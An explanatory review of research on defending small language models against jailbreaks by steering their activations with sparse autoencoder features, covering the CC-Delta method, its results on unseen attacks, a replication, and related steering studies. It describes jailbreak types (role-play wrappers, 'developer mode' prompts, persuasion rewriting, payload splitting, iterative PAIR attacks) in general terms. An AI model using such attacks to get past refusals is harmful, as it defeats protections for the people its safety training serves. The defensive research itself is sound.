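# Why interventions in a sparse feature basis might generalize to unseen jailbreaks

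## Jailbreaks, sparse autoencoders and steering

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. One defence alters the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt and writes a reply. Researchers fit this kind of defence to examples of known jailbreaks, but people keep inventing new ones, so it also needs to work against kinds of attack that weren't in those examples.

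Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, fitted two such defences to the same five kinds of attack. One worked through features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal state into many parts, while the other worked on the internal state directly. Against attacks outside the five, the autoencoder defence gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability on all four models they tested, though it isn't obvious why.

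### One request, three prompts

If a user sends only the sentence "Tell me how to build a bomb", a stock example of a harmful request, a chat model with ordinary safety training refuses.

Now the user pastes the same sentence into a long template with instructions for the model to answer as an amoral, Machiavellian adviser who ignores safety rules. Some models comply with this role-play attack.

In the third version, the user has another language model rephrase the request to include reasons for answering. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to apply them. In their harmless example, "Please quit smoking" becomes a short argument about lung cancer and the damage that quitting can reverse. A harmful request rephrased this way keeps its aim, but the original sentence may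 not appear anywhere in the prompt.

The role-play template is a wrapper attack, which puts the original request, unchanged, inside other text. Persuasion is a re-writer attack, which rephrases or encodes the request itself. Another re-writer splits sensitive words into syllables and hides them in mathematical variables. Researchers also use finer classifications, such as the seven types in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The distinction between wrappers and re-writers matters most here because one can compare the model's internal state on the same words with and without a wrapper, whereas a re-writer usually leaves no matching words to compare.

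Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of P. The judge therefore compares the response with P and does not use T(P), which may be too garbled to reveal what the attacker wanted.

Models differ a lot in how well they resist jailbreaks. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold, and two of the four resisted every attack in the test. The steering experiments use far smaller models, because steering requires access to a model's internals and a suitable autoencoder for that model. Those used by Assogba and colleagues have roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters.

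### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds its output to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation means the vector for one token at one layer.

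The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to look for any concepts it holds one per coordinate. The usual working hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present.

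A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If most concepts are absent most of the time, a model can use these overlapping directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network with two dimensions for five features. When the features were usually present, the network stored two and dropped the other three, but when they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap is unavoidable once the stored features outnumber the dimensions, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes this point for the same kind of toy network.

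In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. Moving the activation one unit along one feature's direction therefore raises the reading along each neighbouring direction by about 0.31, even though the neighbouring concepts are unrelated to the change. In a large model, the overlaps are presumably much smaller but more numerous. It is uncertain how much of this toy picture carries over to real networks, as "Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges.

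### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It takes an activation h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector and applies a function σ that sets most of the entries to zero. The result, z, is much longer than h, with between about 65,000 and 131,000 entries in the experiments of Assogba and colleagues. The second line, the decoder, turns z back into an approximation of h. This approximation, ĥ, equals b_dec plus z₁ times the first column of W_dec, plus z₂ times the second column, and so on. Each entry of z thus has its own direction in activation space, given by its decoder column. Researchers call the entry together with its direction a feature.

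Copying h to ĥ would be a trivial task for so large a network if it could use every feature at once, so training adds a penalty. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the i-th decoder column. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. (The length ‖dᵢ‖ is in there because the network could otherwise escape the penalty by making every zᵢ tiny and every column long.) Other designs get sparsity from σ itself. *LangFIR* (2026) describes the two common ones: TopK keeps only the K largest entries, and JumpReLU zeroes every entry below a learned threshold.

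An SAE always loses some information when it reconstructs an activation. The SAEs trained by Templeton and colleagues, the largest with about 34 million features, used fewer than 300 features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The difference between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. A defence that replaced h with ĥ would discard e on every token, so Assogba and colleagues add it back after making their change.

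The training objective of an SAE has no term for harmfulness, refusal or how the model later uses the activation. The SAE learns whichever directions let it reconstruct activations with few active features, so finding out whether the model's behaviour depends on any of them takes a separate experiment.

### Steering by mean difference

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. The simplest way to get the vector is to subtract. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, and takes the difference between their activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. For a defence against jailbreaks the calculation is

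v = (mean activation on plain harmful requests) − (mean activation on the same requests inside jailbreaks)

and the model then runs with h + αv in place of h, where α sets the strength. The idea is to push a jailbroken prompt back towards the state in which the model would have refused. Too large an α spoils the text, as Panickssery and colleagues found with their own vectors.

Here is an invented example with three dimensions and two requests.

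| | Request A | Request B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | (4, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 2) | (5, 1, 1) |
| In a role-play wrapper | (1, 5, 0) | (3, 5, 2) | (2, 5, 1) |

The difference of the means is v = (3, −4, 0). With α = 0.5, the model adds (1.5, −2, 0). This moves wrapped request A from (1, 5, 0) to (2.5, 3, 0), about halfway back to its position without the wrapper.

Suppose that the first number tracks the model's representation of how harmful the request is, the second how much the prompt resembles a script, and the third the topic. The topic cancels out of v because each request appears on both sides of the subtraction. The script component remains, and it is the largest part of v because every jailbreak in the sample happened to be role-play. Adding v to a persuasion prompt at (2, 0, 1), which doesn't resemble a script, gives (3.5, −2, 1). The harm value rises as intended, but the script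 value falls to −2, which no prompt in the sample produced, so the model's behavior there is unpredictable. Adding (1.5, 0, 0) instead would raise the harm value by the same amount and leave the script value at 0.

Dense steering, which uses a vector computed from raw activations, may pick up every difference between the two sets of prompts, wanted or not, and superposition may then spread the steering effect to overlapping concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) reports some direct evidence of this mixing. An "unsafe" vector computed from the difference between unsafe and safe responses contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem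 more to noise in the data, which leads to a different explanation of why an SAE might help.

The decoder columns of an SAE can also be used as steering vectors. Raising feature i by an amount c changes the decoder's output by c times column i. If that column is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c is 2, the activation moves by (1.2, 0, 1.6). To steer with several features, one adds up their columns, each weighted by how far that feature should move. The columns can still overlap, so an SAE does not eliminate interference, but it provides a list of candidate directions, some of which can be left out.

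### What exactly is sparse

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is sparse because only a few of its features are active on each token. In the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, about 73 of roughly 65,000 features are active on an average token, and the active set changes from token to token. Sparse selection means that the experimenter chooses a small subset of features to steer with and uses the same subset for every token and prompt. Assogba and colleagues needed to steer with tens to hundreds of features for a strong effect.

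The vector that finally enters the model is not sparse in either sense. Write Δ for the mean difference in feature values, and m for a mask with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for the rest. The steered activation is the decoded, shifted features plus the reconstruction error:

W_dec(z + α m⊙Δ) + b_dec + (h − W_dec z − b_dec) = h + α W_dec(m⊙Δ)

Everything that depends on the current token cancels except h, leaving h plus one fixed vector that usually has no zero entries. One can compute this vector in advance and then delete the SAE. Assogba and colleagues checked this on all four models and found only rounding differences.

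At run time, sparse and dense steering both add a constant vector, so any difference in results must come from the choice of vector. If the mask selects every feature, the sparse steering vector is the difference between the mean reconstructions, which equals the dense mean-difference vector for the same tokens, apart from reconstruction error. Most of what an SAE can contribute must therefore come from leaving features out.

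### Detecting a jailbreak and changing the response

A detector classifies a prompt, a response or an activation as harmful or harmless. It may be a separate moderation model or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations or features. Someone still has to decide what to do when it flags something. Steering instead changes the model's computation, and in its basic form it does so on every prompt, including harmless ones. This is why papers on steering report losses in general ability as well as gains in safety. When Assogba and colleagues compared their defence with a commercial moderation filter, they gave the filter the undefended model's ability scores because the filter doesn't change the model. That is reasonable, but it ignores harmless prompts that the filter blocks by mistake.

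Detecting jailbreaks with a feature and steering the model with it also require different evidence, and a good detection result is at most a hint that steering will work. A feature that fires on the stock phrases of a role-play template could identify that template perfectly and have no influence on whether the model complies. Templeton and colleagues test separately whether the concept is present when a feature fires and whether changing the feature changes what the model writes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists monitoring a feature and changing behaviour through it as separate uses.

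### Unseen attacks and four explanations

An attack is in-distribution for a defence if examples of that attack type were used to fit the defence, even when the harmful requests in the test are new. An attack is unseen if no examples of its type were used to fit or tune the defence. Tuning counts because a researcher who picks the steering strength based on scores for a new attack has used that attack to design the defence. "Unseen" refers only to the defence, and the model's safety training may well have included similar prompts.

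There are four possible explanations for why steering with selected SAE features might work better on unseen attacks. The invariance explanation is that selection keeps features that cause the model's behaviour in the same way under every attack and drops those specific to the attacks in the fitting data. Assogba and colleagues similarly suggest that their features are "tied to the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface-level formatting". The regularization explanation is that restricting the steering vector to a few directions reduces the noise in estimating it, whatever those directions mean. The shared-mechanism explanation is that jailbreaks all act on the model in much the same way, so most reasonable methods fitted to some of them will transfer to others. The artifact explanation is that the apparent advantage comes from the experiment itself: the position of the tokens it compares,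 test attacks that resemble the training attacks, broken outputs that count as safe, or more careful tuning of one method than the other.

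## The main experiment: sparse steering on attacks it was not fitted to

Assogba and colleagues call their defence Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. They first described it in February 2026 and later revised the paper for a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In the revised version, they test the defence against thirteen attacks.

### How CC-Delta chooses features

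The method starts from pairs, each made up of a harmful request and the same request inside a wrapper. A token's activation depends on all the text before it. The tokens of "Tell me how to build a bomb" therefore have different activations when they follow a page of role-play instructions, even though the words are the same. CC-Delta compares only these shared tokens and ignores the rest of the wrapper. (Surrounding text can change how the model splits the first and last words of a request into tokens, so the matching step tolerates up to three mismatches at the edges.)

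For each pair, the method runs the SAE on the shared tokens, averages each feature over them, and subtracts:

d = (mean feature values in the plain request) − (mean feature values on the same tokens in the wrapper)

A positive entry in d means that the wrapper reduced that feature. The 2,020 pairs give each feature 2,020 differences, which CC-Delta uses to select the features it keeps.

It begins by discarding every feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs. The reasoning is that a shift this common probably reflects the templates' format and has little to do with the jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues found that skipping this step made the results worse.

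CC-Delta then runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each remaining feature to check whether its differences lean consistently to one side of zero. The test drops the zeros, ranks the other differences by size, and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. It doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. With 65,000 or more features, a plain 5% cutoff could let thousands through by chance, so CC-Delta adds the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features to 5%.

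The features that pass receive a score,

R = |median of the differences| / (standard deviation of the differences + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. CC-Delta steers with the n features that score highest, and the user chooses n.

An invented example with 100 pairs shows how these rules work together.

| Feature | Differences | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 98 pairs, 0 in 2 | 2.94 | Discarded as too common |
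| B | 2 in 70 pairs, 0 in 30 | 1.4 | R ≈ 2.2 |
| C | 9 in 40 pairs, 0 in 60 | 3.6 | R = 0 |
| D | 5 in 50 pairs, −5 in 50 | 0 | Fails the Wilcoxon test |

Feature C has the largest mean shift but scores zero, because more than half of its differences are zero, so its median is zero. To score above zero, a feature has to shift in at least half of the pairs, and to pass the opening filter it can't shift in more than 95% of them. Within that range, the score is higher for shifts that are common and uniform in size. If a feature shifts by the same amount in a fraction p of pairs and not at all in the others, its score is about 1/√(p(1−p)), which rises from 2 when p is just over one half to 4.6 when p is 95%. The calculation pools all five wrappers, so it doesn't test whether a feature shifts under each of them.

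When the model runs, CC-Delta shifts each selected feature by α times its mean difference. It does this at every token in the prompt and the reply, except special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

### What remains when every feature is selected

At run time, CC-Delta is equivalent to adding the fixed vector v = α W_dec(m⊙Δ). Assogba and colleagues found that adding this vector is 13 to 29 times faster than running the SAE.

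If the mask keeps every feature, v differs from dense steering only through the reconstruction error, and a short calculation gives the difference exactly. By the definition of the error e, the decoder's output satisfies W_dec z = h − e − b_dec for any activation h. Averaging this over the plain requests and over the wrapped ones, and then subtracting, removes the constant b_dec and leaves

W_dec Δ = D − E

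where D is the difference between the mean activations (plain minus wrapped, on the shared tokens) and E is the same difference computed on the reconstruction errors. D is the ordinary dense steering vector for those tokens, and E is zero if the SAE's errors are the same on average with and without a wrapper.

Leaving features out removes their contributions:

v = α (D − E − Σ Δⱼ dⱼ), with the sum taken over the features j that are not selected

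where dⱼ is the decoder column of feature j. The case for sparse steering is therefore a claim that the deleted parts of D do harm, and the rival explanations disagree about what kind of harm.

### Requests, attacks and models

Assogba and colleagues took harmful requests from two public collections, StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and had 808 after removing duplicates. They used half for fitting and half for testing, and applied twelve fixed attacks to each. They chose attacks that earlier work had found effective and that succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of their models.

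Five wrappers supplied the 404 × 5 = 2,020 pairs for fitting. One is AIM, the Machiavellian role-play prompt. Another casts the model as an evil confidant. Two "developer mode" prompts ask for an uncensored answer next to the normal one, and the last asks for an article in the style of Wikipedia. Four of the five work by giving the model a persona or a special mode, so the sample of jailbreaks is fairly narrow.

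Seven of the twelve attacks were unseen:

- Few Shot JSON, a wrapper that places the request among harmless question-and-answer pairs in a data format. Assogba and colleagues kept it out of the fitting data because its structure differs most from that of the other wrappers.
- Payload splitting, the re-writer that breaks up sensitive words and hides the pieces in variables.
- Five kinds of persuasion from the catalogue by Zeng and colleagues: evidence, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, logical appeal and misrepresentation.

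The average over these seven attacks mostly reflects persuasion. The thirteenth attack, PAIR, is a separate test in which an attacking language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers.

The four models are Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The main baseline is dense steering in the style of Panickssery and colleagues, with a vector computed from the same pairs. However, this vector averages over all the tokens in each prompt, including the wrapper's, whereas CC-Delta averages over only the shared tokens. The experiment also includes Linear-AcT, a dense method that fits a separate linear adjustment to each activation coordinate at layers throughout the network.

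Both CC-Delta and dense steering act at a single middle layer. Assogba and colleagues tried the middle layer and its neighbours, picked the one with the best results on validation data, and then applied dense steering at the same layer. If they picked it using CC-Delta's results, the choice may have slightly favoured CC-Delta. This can't explain the gap on Qwen, where they had no choice of layer because only one suitable SAE existed.

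### How the experiment measures safety and ability

The safety score comes from the automatic judges in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). One judge is a language model with a rubric. It records whether an answer explicitly refuses, and rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is, with instructions to give the higher rating when in doubt. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, one combines them by a formula that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) spells out:

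score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer that complies, with a 5 for convincingness and a 3 for specificity, scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A string of random words also scores 0, because it is neither convincing nor specific, even though it doesn't refuse. Assogba and colleagues average this judge's score with that of a small model trained to imitate it, and define safety as 1 minus the result, so a model that has broken down completely counts as perfectly safe.

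To guard against this, they also measure three kinds of ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and a language-model judge rates the fluency of the text. But the judge rates only replies to harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. A steered model might refuse those requests fluently and still produce gibberish when a request includes a jailbreak, which would raise the safety score without lowering the fluency score.

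Each steering method has settings that trade safety against ability. To compare methods, Assogba and colleagues choose each method's safest settings among those that lower none of the three ability scores by more than a fixed limit, such as 0.10. CC-Delta has two settings, the strength α and the number of features n, while dense steering has only the strength. Searching over two settings can get closer to the limit, but it also gives more chances to find a high score by luck. In describing this rule, they don't mention separate prompts for tuning. If they used scores on the unseen attacks to choose settings, those attacks weren't strictly unseen.

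### Results across all twelve attacks

Here are the safety scores, out of 100, at a limit of 0.10. They appear to pool all twelve fixed attacks, seen and unseen. The reminder column is for a much simpler defence, which tells the model to behave responsibly in a sentence or two added before the prompt.

| Model | Undefended | Reminder | Dense steering | Linear-AcT | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
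| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | no figure | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 68.8 | 70.4 |

CC-Delta beats dense steering on every model, but its lead is only 0.4 points on Gemma 9B, compared with 13.1 on Qwen. On Qwen, Linear-AcT comes within 1.6 points of CC-Delta and loses less ability on average, so CC-Delta's large lead there is mostly over one particular dense method. On Llama, dense steering gains nothing, and its ability scores are almost the same as the undefended model's, which suggests that no setting strong enough to help stayed within the limit. The reminder does better than CC-Delta on Llama, with almost no loss of ability.

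With no effective limit on how much ability the model can lose, every steering method reaches a safety score of at least 97, but the output becomes incoherent. CC-Delta, for example, scores 99.3 for safety on Llama and 0.0 for fluency. Scores at the strict limit are therefore more informative, though the steering there is also weaker.

Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model to behave safely even when something disturbs its activations, reached higher safety than CC-Delta at the 0.10 limit on all four models. However, it used about twice as much data and usually made the model considerably worse at following instructions. A commercial moderation filter applied to the prompts also scored higher than CC-Delta at this limit, between 79 and 84.

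### Results on unseen attacks

Assogba and colleagues graph safety against ability for the seven unseen attacks alone. CC-Delta has the better trade-off on all four models. The gap is widest on Llama, which loses much of its ability under dense steering as safety rises.

On Gemma 9B, dense steering did better than CC-Delta on attacks like those in the fitting data but worse on unseen attacks. If one method were simply stronger, it would have done better on both. This reversal is the best evidence in the paper that the two kinds of steering differ in how well they transfer, although it comes from a single model. It also helps explain why the pooled scores for Gemma 9B are so close.

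The PAIR figures are for an entirely unseen attack. They are on a scale from 0 to 1, with a larger loss of ability allowed (0.25).

| Model | Undefended | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.341 |

On Llama the difference is large. On Gemma 9B, CC-Delta still leads the other steering methods but leaves the model easy to jailbreak. The moderation filter did better than CC-Delta there, scoring 0.385 when it screened prompts and 0.431 when it screened answers. A theory of why sparse steering generalizes must therefore also explain why it generalizes so much better on Llama than on Gemma 9B.

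Stronger steering mainly hurt instruction following. As safety rose, IFEval scores fell roughly linearly, while MMLU scores often held steady. The steering may make the model less responsive to instructions in general. Many jailbreaks consist of instructions, so such a model would resist unfamiliar ones too, even without a feature that represents harm. This would be a version of the shared-mechanism explanation, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

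Assogba and colleagues separately tested over-refusal, meaning how often a defended model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the three ability scores measures this. They warn that the defence can suppress legitimate requests if users apply it too aggressively.

### Removing parts of the method

CC-Delta differs from the dense baseline both in using only the tokens of the request and in selecting SAE features. To separate the effects of these differences, Assogba and colleagues also tested the remaining combinations, but only on Llama.

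| | Tokens of the request only | All tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE features | CC-Delta | Ability falls much faster as safety rises |
| Raw activations | Safety does not improve at any strength | The dense baseline |

The result for raw activations on the request's tokens helps most in understanding CC-Delta, because the vector they produce is D, which CC-Delta would almost reproduce if it kept every feature. D did not improve safety on Llama, but a small subset of its features worked well. Unless reconstruction errors explain the difference, the deleted features must have been cancelling or outweighing the useful effect of the others.

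Assogba and colleagues suspect that dense steering fails without information from the wrapper's own tokens. But CC-Delta doesn't use those tokens either, so this can't be the full explanation. The result fits the invariance explanation if the deleted features were specific to the five wrappers, and the regularization explanation if they were mostly noise.

Another variant used all the tokens, dropped the statistical tests and picked the features with the largest mean differences. Safety was high, but fluency and MMLU scores collapsed. So neither working in an SAE's features nor restricting the steering to some of them helps by itself. This is evidence against the simplest form of the regularization explanation, in which any small set of directions would work. A subtler form is still possible, because the largest mean differences can come from a few extreme examples, and picking features that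 way may let in more noise than it removes.

The description of these experiments doesn't separate seen attacks from unseen ones. In discussing the limits of their method, Assogba and colleagues do note that it still outperformed the alternatives on re-writers. But without separate results for seen and unseen attacks, it is hard to tell whether selecting features improves transfer in particular or improves steering on all attacks.

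They also tested whether a better SAE makes a better defence. For 13 SAEs for the Gemma models, trained to different levels of sparsity, they measured the average number of active features per token and the share of variance that each SAE failed to reconstruct. Neither measure consistently predicted the trade-off between safety and ability. If the advantage came from the SAE's own sparsity separating concepts more cleanly, one would expect some trend. The lack of one suggests that the choice of features matters more, although 13 SAEs from one family are a limited sample.

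### The features that CC-Delta selects

If the invariance explanation is right, the selected features should relate to harm, refusal or the way jailbreaks work. Assogba and colleagues list the top 25 for Llama, with automatically generated descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online database of SAE features. Here are six of them.

| Rank | Description, shortened | Mean value, plain request | Mean value, wrapped |
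|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal issues about free speech and assembly | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Punctuation in web links and citations | 11.1 | silent |
| 3 | Music artists and their accomplishments | 11.0 | silent |
| 4 | Health-conscious drinks | 10.9 | silent |
| 6 | Java classes for input and output | 10.9 | silent |
| 9 | Interest or involvement in activities | 10.8 | 8.4 |

Most of the others are just as unrelated to the subject, including circular shapes, a German preposition and a framework for building websites. Such descriptions are often wrong, and Assogba and colleagues avoided using them to choose features. When they inspected the music feature, they found that many of the texts that activate it also mention danger or other sensitive topics. Still, they conclude that the defence is hard to explain by interpreting its features one at a time.

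All 25 features in the list are weaker inside a jailbreak wrapper, and 19 never fire there. Assogba and colleagues infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates. But in plain requests, those 19 features all have mean values between 10.7 and 11.2. Nineteen unrelated concepts are unlikely to activate at such similar strengths, so it looks more as if a single event switches them all on.

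Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, found an event of this kind when they reproduced CC-Delta. They were testing a measure of how much context a feature depends on. The measure uses gradients to estimate how strongly each token influences the feature, then computes how widely that influence is spread. A feature that depends on a single token scores zero.

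The replication team used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama. They describe it as the same model that Assogba and colleagues used, but the original experiment used the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE came from the same family as the original SAE and was applied at the same layer. On Few Shot JSON, sparse steering raised safety from 0.511 to about 0.89, while a dense vector of matched length lowered it to 0.343. So sparse steering again outperformed dense steering on this unseen attack, this time with a different team and a related model.

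When Lin and colleagues examined the 25 selected features, 21 of them had a value of zero. These fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request. Nothing comes before that token, so its activation can't reflect what the rest of the request asks for. If a request starts with "Tell", the activation on that token is the same whether or not the request goes on to mention a bomb. The features show up in CC-Delta's comparison because a wrapper puts text in front of the request, so the request no longer starts the prompt. A harmless introduction of the same length would presumably switch them off too.

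Lin and colleagues then steered with the two groups of features separately. They tuned the strength for each group and used random directions as a control.

| Steering vector | Length | Safety, Few Shot JSON | Safety, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| The 21 first-token features | 2.04 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| The other 4 features | 2.40 | 0.504 | 0.954 |
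| Random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The first-token features produced the whole gain, and the four features that respond to content produced none. This is evidence against the idea that CC-Delta works by restoring the model's recognition of harm, at least on this model and this attack. The gain is still real, because the first-token features did much better than a random vector of the same length. It is unclear why they work, and Lin and colleagues leave that question to future research.

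A random vector of length 3.19 achieved about 70% of the improvement that all 25 features did. It has no particular connection to jailbreaks, so part of any gain from steering may come from simply disturbing the model. Lin and colleagues report no fluency scores for the random-vector runs, so it is unclear how many of the "safe" answers were garbled.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to the original experiment. The 19 silent features of nearly equal strength look very much like first-token features, but this is an inference from a pattern in the averages. Few Shot JSON is also a wrapper, while most of the other unseen attacks are re-writers. A persuasion prompt, for example, is a new text with its own first token and no wrapper in front of it. If first-token features also protect against persuasion, they are very unlikely to do so by restoring a signal that the attack removed.

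## Other steering experiments, sparse and dense

To show that sparse steering transfers better than dense steering, an experiment has to fit both to the same data and test them on types of attack that aren't in that data. Few experiments besides CC-Delta and its replication do this. Others compare one sparse method with another, or test new requests instead of new attacks. They are still relevant to why sparse steering might generalize, because one made a model more resistant to jailbreaks without using jailbreaks to choose features, and another did so without choosing features at all.

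### Steering with a single feature

An early attempt to defend a model with SAE features did a lot of damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active as it refused, of which fewer than 100 were active on two or more tokens. They tested candidates from these on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreaks, and chose the feature that raised refusals of harmful prompts most consistently.

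To steer, they clamped the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value c whatever the prompt. If its current value is zᵢ and its decoder column is dᵢ, the activation changes from h to

h + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

Only 32 of this SAE's 24,576 features are active on any one token, so zᵢ is usually zero. Clamping therefore adds almost the same vector, c dᵢ, at every token, and that vector is a multiple of a single decoder column.

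| | No steering | c = 10 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K score (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The Crescendo attack works gradually towards a harmful answer over several turns. O'Brien and colleagues didn't use it to choose the feature or the value of c, so it counts as an unseen attack, although one of its five topics, the Molotov cocktail, had led them to the feature. Steering lowered the attack's success rate, but a system prompt that told the model to consider safety lowered it slightly more, to 29.4%, and left the MMLU score at 68.0%. The experiment had no dense steering vector for comparison.

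The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so over-caution doesn't explain its lower scores. On MMLU it picked answer C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered the scores, sometimes by more than the refusal feature did. The damage therefore seems to come from strongly amplifying a single feature, whatever it represents. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering also raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts, from 60% to 80%, and lowered the GSM8K score from 79% to 61%.

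A broader comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested many ways of making Gemma models write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, and SAE features did worse than simple baselines. The task did not involve jailbreaks, but the result made SAEs look like a poor tool for steering in general.

Assogba and colleagues reply that these two studies steered with only a few features and may have trusted automatic feature descriptions too much. The point about descriptions doesn't apply to O'Brien and colleagues, who found their feature from a refusal and checked its effect directly. In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, Bhargav and Zhu (2025) also complain that existing work lacked a systematic way to select features.

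Steering with a fixed set of features still adds a single vector, so the number of features matters only because a sum of many columns can point in directions that no single column does. In CC-Delta, using more features also tends to lengthen the vector, so stronger steering may explain some of the larger effect that Assogba and colleagues saw with more features. On Llama, they needed so few features that they could inspect each one by hand. The reply plausibly explains why one feature did so much damage, but it leaves open whether the solution is to use more features or better ones.

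### Features chosen without any jailbreaks

Ten features were enough in a more recent experiment. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used answers to 3,958 plain harmful requests to fit a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the vector on jailbreaks. Another model with weaker safety training wrote the answers, and Morise kept two unsafe and two safe ones for each request.

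Morise first measures how often each feature fires on the unsafe answers (p_A) and on the safe ones (p_B). The difference between the two rates is expressed as a Jensen-Shannon divergence,

j = H((p_A + p_B)/2) − ½H(p_A) − ½H(p_B)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is the amount of information, in bits, that one gains about whether an answer is safe by checking whether the feature fires. If a feature fires on 10% of the unsafe answers and 50% of the safe ones, j is about 0.15. If the two rates are equal, j is zero.

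Morise chooses steering features by estimating how a small push along each decoder column would change the firing rates of all the features, rather than by picking the features with the highest divergence. A push v changes a feature's input by the dot product of v with that feature's encoder weights. It changes the feature's firing rate p in proportion to this amount times p(1 − p), so a feature that fires almost always or almost never barely responds. The algorithm adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the shift from the unsafe pattern towards the safe one.

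This rule accounts for the overlap between features, which simpler rules leave out. It can select a feature that fires about equally often on safe and unsafe answers, because pushing along that feature's column moves other features in the right direction. Morise found such features among the rule's top choices.

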